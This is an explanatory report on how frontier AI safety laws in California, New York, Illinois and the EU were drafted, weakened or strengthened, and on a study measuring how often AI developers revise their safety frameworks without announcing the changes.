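An early version of California's SB 1047 excused a developer from most duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. The California Legislature softened this to "provide reasonable assurance". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee then proposed removing the exemption, which made the bill stricter. In August 2024, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, changed the remaining references to "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", according to the bill's supporters in their *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

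Reasonable assurance concerns the model, while reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct. Suppose no existing test can show whether a model would help a novice make a weapon. Its developer cannot give reasonable assurance that it wouldn't, but can still take reasonable care by running the best tests available and adding the usual safeguards.

Courts have long judged what counts as reasonable care, so this change made the duty more predictable. It also made the duty less demanding and closer to the one Californians already owe each other under state negligence law. However, the final bill kept a separate ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and required developers to be able to shut a model down.

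Another August amendment mostly fixed a mistake. People often adapt open models by fine-tuning them, which means training them a little further. Someone who didn't know how much fine-tuning others had already done could not tell whether the total had passed the bill's limit. The amendment counted only each person's own fine-tuning and set a minimum cost of $10 million. It did not reduce the large developers' duties.

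#### Anthropic's letters and the veto

In July 2024, Anthropic asked Wiener to limit enforcement before harm had occurred mainly to companies that failed to publish a safety plan, broke their plan or lied about it. Each company would decide what its plan contained. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* cites a report that many of the August changes followed Anthropic's suggestions, though Wiener did not accept them all.

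Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". The quotation comes from a press report reposted by techyes as *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*. OpenAI opposed the bill and warned that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it.

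The negotiations also made one duty stricter. The Assembly committee had proposed independent audits from 2028, but the final bill required them from 2026.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and said smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. The $100 million condition, which had made the bill more acceptable to small companies, also made it more vulnerable to this objection.

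### SB 53 and disclosure

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, exactly a year later. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess their own thresholds, follow that framework, and report serious incidents. It does not ban the release of a dangerous model or impose a general duty of care. These terms are close to what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024, and the company endorsed the bill before it passed.

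A 2025 version of a California AI bill would have required independent audits from 2030 and set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law does not require audits, but it lowers the threshold to more than 50.

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, which gives the state something to enforce but also gives the company a reason to promise less. If one developer promises a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests and the filter blocks 97%, the state can fine it. A rival that promises "appropriate filters" could block 80% and still argue that it has complied. The law sets no minimum standard that would prevent this.

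### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature changed the RAISE Act before passing it and again after the governor signed it. As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) banned deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required yearly independent audits, protected whistleblowers, and allowed fines of up to 5% of what a developer spent on computing to train its frontier models, or 15% for later violations.

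The New York State Senate's text of June 2025, which both houses passed, kept the ban but dropped the audits and the whistleblower section. It replaced the percentages with maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million. For a developer that had spent less than $200 million on computing, this was an increase:

0.05 × $200 million = $10 million

The change in fines helped the largest developers most. For a developer that had spent $2 billion, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $100 million to $10 million.

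Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE bill on 19 December 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to amend it in January 2026 (Loring, 2026, *New York's RAISE Act*). The amendment (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) repealed and replaced the original article.

The amendments removed the ban on unreasonable risk and the duty to implement "appropriate safeguards" against it. Instead, each large developer defines thresholds for catastrophic risk and describes how it will review its safeguards before release. Suppose a developer's framework allows release whenever the chief executive judges that the benefits exceed the risks. Under the June text, the state could have argued in court that the risk was unreasonable despite the chief executive's judgment. Under the amended text, the developer complies with its framework by following this procedure, so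 the state would need other grounds, such as a misleading statement about the risk.

The amendment also narrowed the duty to report incidents. If a thief had copied Heron's weights, the June text would have required a report within 72 hours, provided the theft was demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Under the amended text, the theft itself is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury, by which time a warning would be much less useful. The maximum fines also fell to a tenth of their earlier level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

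Other changes made the law stricter. The threshold for a catastrophe is now more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from 100 in the June text. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use to the state, normally every three months. They also pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services that administers the law.

The new trigger is harder to classify because it exempts some developers and adds others. In June, the definition of a large developer covered those that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train their frontier models. It now covers those with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies. A start-up that has spent $300 million on training but has no revenue is therefore exempt from most of the duties, although its model may be as dangerous as any other developer's.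 A company above the revenue threshold now has to comply even if its only frontier model cost $60 million to train.

Developers had campaigned hard. In November 2025, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it would oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the bill's author in the Assembly. But Hochul had other reasons to change the bill. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that the amendments brought it closer to California's law, which makes compliance simpler. Eight days before she signed, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. It is unclear from the texts how much each of these factors mattered.

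### Illinois adds audits

SB 1047, an earlier version of SB 53 and the first version of the RAISE Act all included independent audits, but none of these audit provisions became law. Illinois enacted an audit requirement in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315 as using the same template as the California and New York laws. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) consider its audits a significant step beyond those laws.

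The audits are due to start in 2028. Under the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* before its final stages, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report and a summary within 30 days of receiving it.

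The auditor checks whether a developer has substantially complied with the law and its own framework. For Heron, an auditor could confirm that staff used the framework's 200 questions and 60% pass mark, but would not have to judge whether 60% was sensible. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope for another contract the next year. Even so, the audit could catch a developer breaking its own rules, which outsiders usually can't detect.

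The table compares the main versions. It gives the maximum fine for a first violation, then the maximum for later ones, except for SB 53, which has a single maximum.

| Text | Trigger for the main duties | Main duty | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early 2024 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or similar expected performance | Exclude a hazardous capability, or follow a safety plan | 10%, then 30%, of development cost without labour |
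| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 and then vetoed | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in computing | Take reasonable care, do not release a model with an unreasonable risk, have yearly audits | 10%, then 30%, of the model's computing cost |
| SB 53, signed September 2025 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, March 2025 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in computing | Do not deploy a model with an unreasonable risk, have yearly audits | 5%, then 15%, of total computing cost |
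| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Same | Do not deploy a model with an unreasonable risk | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315, 2026 | Same | Publish a framework and follow it, have yearly audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The EU Code of Practice

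The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds detail to the AI Act's broad duties. Independent experts drafted it between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about 1,000 participants. Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Because signing is voluntary, the drafters had to write something the main developers would accept.

The systemic risks listed in the first draft, from November 2024, included cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved from the list of risks that every signatory had to assess to a list of further risks to consider. The final text names four risks: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Automated AI research became part of loss of control. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including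 risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over whether to include discrimination.

The final text of the EU code still requires outside evaluators to test a model before release, with exceptions, such as for a model that is as safe as one already assessed. The code is stricter on this point than the laws in California and New York, which only require a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors.

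For each of the four risks, signatories write their own tiers, decide which level of risk is acceptable, and justify both to the EU's AI Office. The AI Office therefore first judges signatories by criteria they wrote themselves. But it can disagree with them, and the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A US state that disagrees with a developer's thresholds has no comparable power under these laws.

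By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the code, along with many smaller companies. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. A company that refuses must still comply with the law and show in some other way that it does.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

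In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet both California's law and the EU code. It is a good example of the criteria a developer writes when the law requires criteria without specifying them.

The laws broadened what OpenAI has to consider. Its new document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than in its older Preparedness Framework, and again lists manipulation as a risk.

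The tiers are mostly similar to those in the older framework. For cyberattacks, the third and highest tier repeats the main wording of that framework's Critical threshold. The second covers a model that gives small organisations "substantial capability uplift", for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI calls these thresholds measurable but, as with the older framework, doesn't publish the test scores that would suggest a model has reached one.

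OpenAI gives no tiers for manipulation, though it is one of the four risks for which the code requires measurable tiers. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That may be right for influence campaigns, which depend on how people use a model over time. The published document is a summary of what OpenAI gives the EU, so the full version may contain more.

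OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If the remaining risk is higher than OpenAI considers acceptable, it will not deploy the model without further safeguards. It does not state a maximum probability of harm or say how much evidence would be enough.

The new document also has no explicit equivalent of the older framework's rule on halting development of Critical models. It lets OpenAI approve continued development if the risk is acceptable. This could matter in California, because OpenAI designates the new document as its framework under state law. OpenAI says that the two documents together describe its practices, so a court might consider the older one, for example if OpenAI had misled the public about it. But the state could more easily enforce the halting rule if it were in the new document.

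### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026), but nobody can enforce it in court.

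The six companies thus accepted outside auditors, a requirement that legislators had repeatedly dropped from state bills. The accord could bring in audits before Illinois requires them in 2028, but it carries no legal penalty. If an auditor finds a serious problem, only publicity or pressure from the White House would make the company fix it.

### Whether lobbying weakened the rules

The final US laws are mostly weaker than the original bills, and developers lobbied throughout. Lobbying may not have caused every change, and not every change was necessarily for the worse.

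| Change | Problem with the earlier text | Effect on the duty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: count only a person's own fine-tuning | People could not know how much others had done | None for large developers |
| SB 1047: a cost condition instead of expected performance | Performance is hard to predict before training | Lower, and more so as computing gets cheaper |
| SB 1047: "care" instead of "assurance" | Unclear what evidence would give assurance | Lower |
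| RAISE Act: no ban on unreasonable risk | "Unreasonable" had no precise meaning | Much lower |
| RAISE Act: theft of weights reportable only after injury | Perhaps too many minor reports | Lower |
| RAISE Act: catastrophe starts at 50 people instead of 100 | None obvious | Higher |
| RAISE Act: regular summaries of risk from internal use | No regular reports on internal use | Higher |

The best evidence that a developer influenced a bill's text comes from SB 1047, because Anthropic put its requests in writing and Wiener made several of the changes within weeks. The evidence is less direct for the RAISE Act. The June text no longer included the audits and the amended text no longer included the ban, but neither text shows who asked for these changes.

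Comparing a law with its first draft can also exaggerate the effect of lobbying, because a legislator who expects to bargain may ask for more than she wants. Every act that passed added duties to the law as it stood in 2023. Comparison with the first draft can miss some lobbying too, because a legislator who expects opposition may leave a strict rule out of that draft.

Developers sometimes ask for rules, too. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and in 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. In November 2026, he and Altman proposed limits on the pace or capability of AI that go well beyond any of these laws. Such requests may be sincere and still benefit the company. Anthropic already had a published framework when SB 53 made one compulsory, so complying took less work for it than for a competitor without one. Wei and colleagues add that many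 companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

Developers' motives are a reason to examine what a rule leaves out, though they do not settle whether the rule is good. SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act would have let the state challenge a release that the developer considered acceptable, but the laws that replaced them do not. Developers fairly complained that they might learn what "unreasonable" meant only in court. Legislators could have addressed this by letting a regulator publish guidance or approve a developer's thresholds in advance. Instead, they dropped the ban, which removed the vagueness but also left developers to decide how much risk is acceptable.

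## How revisions are disclosed and restrained

State laws in California, New York and Illinois make large developers follow their own safety frameworks, but a developer can rewrite its framework. If a filter blocks fewer dangerous requests than the developer promised, the developer can improve the filter or promise less. Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring developers to explain their revisions. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu measured how much a reader can learn from those explanations.

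### Measuring silent revisions

Zhu collected 43 public versions of the frameworks of twelve developers, along with whatever each developer had published about its changes. The study compares twelve pairs of consecutive versions, from the seven developers that had revised theirs, in four steps:

1. List every commitment in the older version, from things the company says it "must" do to things it "may" do.
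2. Find the matching passage in the newer version. Record whether the commitment stayed the same, became stronger, became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Then look for new commitments.
3. Decide whether each change is material, for example because it alters a threshold or who is responsible.
4. Read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. Ask whether a reader would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

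This produced 710 commitments to classify. A change is "announced" if the reader would learn which commitment changed and how. It is "partially announced" if the company named the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence" when it made its reviews less frequent. A change is "silent" if the company mentioned neither the commitment nor its group.

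Zhu then calculates a silent revision rate in two ways:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite had 86 material changes. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partially announced 31 and did not announce 27, although it had published more than 14,000 words about the rewrite. The share of undisclosed changes is 67% if partially announced changes are included (the strict rate) and 31% if they are not (the lenient rate).

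### Two thirds of the changes

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The other eight pairs had 392 material changes. On the strict reading, 252 of them (64%) were silent, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 69%. On the lenient reading, 118 (30%) were.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Changed older commitments that became weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
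| Anthropic, 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

Some of the unannounced changes were important. In 2025, OpenAI added a footnote under which a model derived from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. OpenAI did not mention this change in its changelog.

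Companies can also replace a file without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, and most only corrected things like spelling. But by late March 2025, Meta had narrowed its framework this way to exclude models that match but don't surpass the most capable ones.

#### Weaker promises and new ones

Across all twelve pairs, 306 commitments from the older versions changed materially. Zhu classified 230 of them (75%) as weakened, including those the company removed or moved elsewhere. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened when it became stronger in one way and weaker in another. Without those 54 mixed cases, the share is 70%.

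The 75% also leaves out 173 new commitments. If they are included, 230 of 479 changes (48%) were weakenings. Companies loosened many old promises and added many new ones. A count can't show whether a framework became stricter overall, because it weights a promise to pause training the same as a promise to publish a report.

Readers were less likely to learn about a weakening than a strengthening. On the strict reading, 130 of 187 weakenings (70%) were silent, compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). A gap this large would be unlikely by chance if the changes were independent, but changes in the same revision share an author and an announcement, which makes the evidence weaker. On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears, at 33% and 30%. Companies left out weakenings and strengthenings completely at similar rates, but they described weakenings more vaguely.

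Zhu considers two explanations. People who write a changelog may think in broad themes and overlook individual commitments, much as Vaughan found that specialists at NASA could not see the combined effect of their separate decisions. That would hide strengthenings as well as loosenings. Alternatively, organisations may be keener to describe what they add than what they loosen. Zhu thinks the second explanation fits better, but does not claim that anyone meant to hide changes. With only 54 strengthenings to compare, the pattern is best treated as suggestive.

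#### Changelogs and redlines

The strict rate was 61% when companies listed their changes and 70% when they described them in prose, a surprisingly small difference that could easily be chance. Revisions with longer lists tended to have lower rates, but eight revisions are too few to say how much listing helps.

A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, discloses more than a changelog. Zhu traced one of Anthropic's redlined revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes among 61 commitments, all marked in the redline. Someone who had read only the changelog and the note on Anthropic's website would have missed two of them, at least in part. But a redline also marks trivial edits, and this one did not make clear the direction of two of the five changes.

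### How reliable the coding is

The study's main weakness is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who also designed the rules and settled the disagreements. Anthropic's Claude models did the first pass, three repeat runs and a blind re-coding of 249 disputed cases. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50. Models from one company may misread a passage in the same way, and Anthropic's policy is among the documents they coded.

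Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between coders. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. The two additional models agreed with Zhu almost perfectly on whether a change was material, with alphas of 0.94 and 1.00. Agreement was only about 0.6 on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent, which is below the 0.667 usually needed for even tentative conclusions.

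Re-examining the disputed cases lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, but it lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. The finding that readers miss most changes in some respect is therefore fairly solid. The share of changes that companies left out altogether is much less certain, because it depends more on how the disputed cases are judged.

The rate also depends on how finely one divides a document. If a company rewrites a paragraph containing three commitments and mentions only one of the changes, that counts as two silent changes out of three by commitment, but as one announced change by paragraph. When Zhu counted by section, treating a section as announced if any change in it was, the strict rate fell to 49%. No comparable figure exists for other industries, so nobody can say whether AI companies are unusually bad at announcing changes.

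### Weaker text and weaker practice

Stelling and colleagues examined fewer revisions and reached a similar conclusion about their direction. They graded companies on 65 criteria, mostly adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice among its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with methods already in use.

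xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, and both lost points on several criteria. In February 2025, xAI had committed to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some cases. By August, it had dropped the commitment to outside testing and wrote only that it "may" notify law enforcement. Google DeepMind changed a statement that it "will" update its safety cases into one that it "may" do so if necessary. It also allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models.

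Stelling and colleagues warn that a company can simplify its public document while improving its internal practice, so a weaker text does not have to mean weaker practice. Suppose Heron's developer replaces "blocks at least 99% of dangerous requests" with "uses appropriate filters", and in the same month improves the filter from 99% to 99.9%. The promise is much weaker, but the number of dangerous requests that get through falls from ten in 1,000 to one. A company can also tighten its controls without revising its framework, as OpenAI did in autumn 2026.

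The text still matters because a state can enforce it and it remains if the company's priorities change. Outsiders also have few ways to check the company's practice directly. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies 0% for internal audits of AI risk, and none of the twelve had promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

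California requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It does not have to give advance notice, so it could loosen a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new threshold on 2 March and publish the revised framework and justification on 31 March.

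DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification". Zhu uses the word "material" for single commitments, while in the law it describes a change to the framework, so a company might argue that dropping one commitment out of 70 is not a material modification. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

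A less noticed provision could strengthen California's rules. A developer's framework must describe how it will be revised, including what triggers an update, and the developer must comply with the framework. If Heron's developer promised to announce any loosening 60 days in advance, the state could enforce that promise. But the law does not require one, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise against making it.

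The EU's Code of Practice is more demanding. Signatories must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think a framework's adequacy "has been or will be materially undermined", as Kennedys explains. They must include a changelog with each update explaining how and why the framework changed, and get the update to the AI Office within five business days. The AI Office can therefore compare the old and new versions even when the public can't.

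Zhu thinks a company can satisfy both sets of rules with a general statement, such as saying that its safeguard requirements are now less prescriptive. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but there is no sign of an improvement.

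Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic partly does this in a separate compliance document with a dated list of changes. However, Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so nobody outside the company can check the list against them. A company could also bury one serious change among 85 minor ones. Even then, listing the change would be better than omitting it, because only one journalist or competitor needs to find it.

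### Powers to update the compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a set period. It can also add benchmarks or designate an individual model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

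The Act lists improved algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons to change the threshold. Improved algorithms are a reason to lower it, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it.

The Commission had not changed the threshold by 27 July 2026, the date of the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. If the threshold stays the same, developers know which models it covers, but the AI Office may have to spend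 time on models that are no longer unusual.

California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, it must recommend to the Legislature whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. The Legislature would have to pass a new law to adopt the recommendations. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold without new legislation.

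The department has to consider whether developers could tell before training if a definition covers them, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders could verify it. All three criteria favour counting operations over testing capabilities. The department must also follow any federal definition as far as that fits the purposes of the state law. AGORA's text sets no deadline for the Legislature to respond, so an outdated threshold could stay in place even if every year the department recommends replacing it.

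### Deciding in advance how criteria may change

A duty to explain a revision applies only after someone has decided to make it. Medicine has procedures that set in advance who can make a change and on what grounds. The table compares three of these procedures with a published list of changes.

| Procedure | Who may revise | Evidence needed | Direction | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predetermined change control plan | The company, within a plan that the regulator has authorised | The updated device passes the tests in the plan | Only the planned changes to the device, while the tests stay the same | The regulator sees the plan in advance |
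| Special protocol assessment | The regulator and the company together, or the regulator alone | For the regulator alone, an important scientific issue discovered after the trial began | Stricter or looser | In writing |
| Approval by an independent board | The board, at the researchers' request | Enough to persuade the board that the risks remain reasonable | Either, but urgent protective changes can start immediately | Before the change, unless it is urgent |
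| Published list of changes | The developer | None | Either | Usually when the change takes effect, or later |

#### Predetermined change control plans

Software in a medical device may improve as its maker retrains it on new data. A significant change normally needs a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, US law has allowed a company to instead ask the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes along with the device. For AI devices, the FDA expects the plan to describe the intended changes, how the company will make and test them, and their benefits and risks.

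Suppose a company's program looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Under its plan, the company may retrain the program with images from more hospitals, as long as it still finds at least 90% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags at most 15% of healthy ones. A new version that finds 92% and flags 14% can go into use without another application to the FDA. The company would have to apply again before using a version that finds 96% but flags 20%, even if some doctors would prefer it.

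An AI developer could use a similar plan for routine updates to Heron, with an outside body approving the tests. The plan would work less well for a model with unexpected new abilities, since nobody would have written tests for them. Heron also has thousands of intended uses, unlike an X-ray program, which has only one.

A company that keeps retraining and retesting a program that is slightly too weak will probably pass by luck eventually. A good plan therefore has to limit how often the company can use the same test data, as well as set the pass mark.

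#### Special protocol assessments

Before starting an important drug trial, a company can ask the FDA to agree that the trial's design, including its main outcome and planned analysis, would be adequate to support approval. The FDA aims to respond within 45 days. Once the trial has begun, the agreement can change only if the company and the FDA both consent in writing, or if the FDA finds a substantial scientific issue essential to judging whether the drug is safe or effective. An agreement does not guarantee approval, because the drug may still fail or turn out to be harmful.

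Under such an agreement, Heron's developer could not have dropped the 70 leaked questions on its own. It would have had to show the evidence to the other party, which could agree to a replacement test. But if both parties wanted the model released, they could agree to relax a good test, so the agreement needs to be public.

The FDA can withdraw an agreement even after a company has run a successful trial under it. Amarin had an agreement for a trial of Vascepa, a drug derived from fish oil, in people already taking statins. The drug met the trial's goal of lowering triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. But in October 2013 the FDA withdrew the agreement because studies of other drugs had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides in such patients prevents heart attacks.

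In a larger trial reported in 2018, Vascepa reduced serious cardiovascular events by about a quarter, although some researchers think the mineral oil in the placebo exaggerated the benefit. In 2019 the FDA approved the drug to reduce the risk of such events. The later result doesn't show that the FDA was wrong in 2013, when it had no direct evidence that the drug prevented heart attacks. But Amarin had met the criterion it was given and had to wait six more years.

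A 45-day review of each test could take longer than the gap between AI models. Anthropic, for example, finished a new internal model every five or six weeks between July and October 2026. Developers could avoid this problem by agreeing on tests for a whole series of models.

#### Approval by an independent board

In the United States, an ethics committee called an institutional review board must approve most medical research on people. Researchers need its approval before they change an approved study, unless the change is necessary to remove an immediate danger to the participants. They can therefore stop giving a harmful dose immediately, but need approval to increase a dose. The backfit rule for US reactors does roughly the opposite, because it makes criteria harder to tighten.

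An AI developer could adopt the same rule and tighten a threshold immediately, but wait for a board's decision before loosening one. Someone would have to decide which changes count as loosening. Disputes would be common, since 54 of the 306 changed commitments in Zhu's study were both tightened and loosened. It would be safest to send every mixed change to the board.

No AI company in Stelling and colleagues' study had a board like this. Anthropic came closest. Its directors approve changes to its policy, and it consults its Long-Term Benefit Trust about them but doesn't need the trust's consent. Google DeepMind said that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates, but didn't name them.

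A board can also approve things it should reject. In 2009, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office invented a surgical gel and submitted a fake study of it to three commercial review boards. Two rejected the study, but the third approved it unanimously. Researchers could choose among these boards and paid for the reviews, so the boards had an incentive to be lenient. A developer that picks and pays its own board would give it the same incentive.

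#### A published list of every change

Publishing a complete list is the easiest of these procedures to adopt, since the developer needs nobody's permission and keeps full control, but it can still help. After Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, readers told the company that two passages were unclear, and it reworded both within six weeks.

A list of changes restrains a company only if someone reads it and the company cares about the reaction. A competitor may take a published relaxation as permission to relax its own rules. Developers can also stop publishing the list when it matters most. Anthropic has provided redlines for five of its revisions, but not for its February 2026 rewrite, which was the largest.
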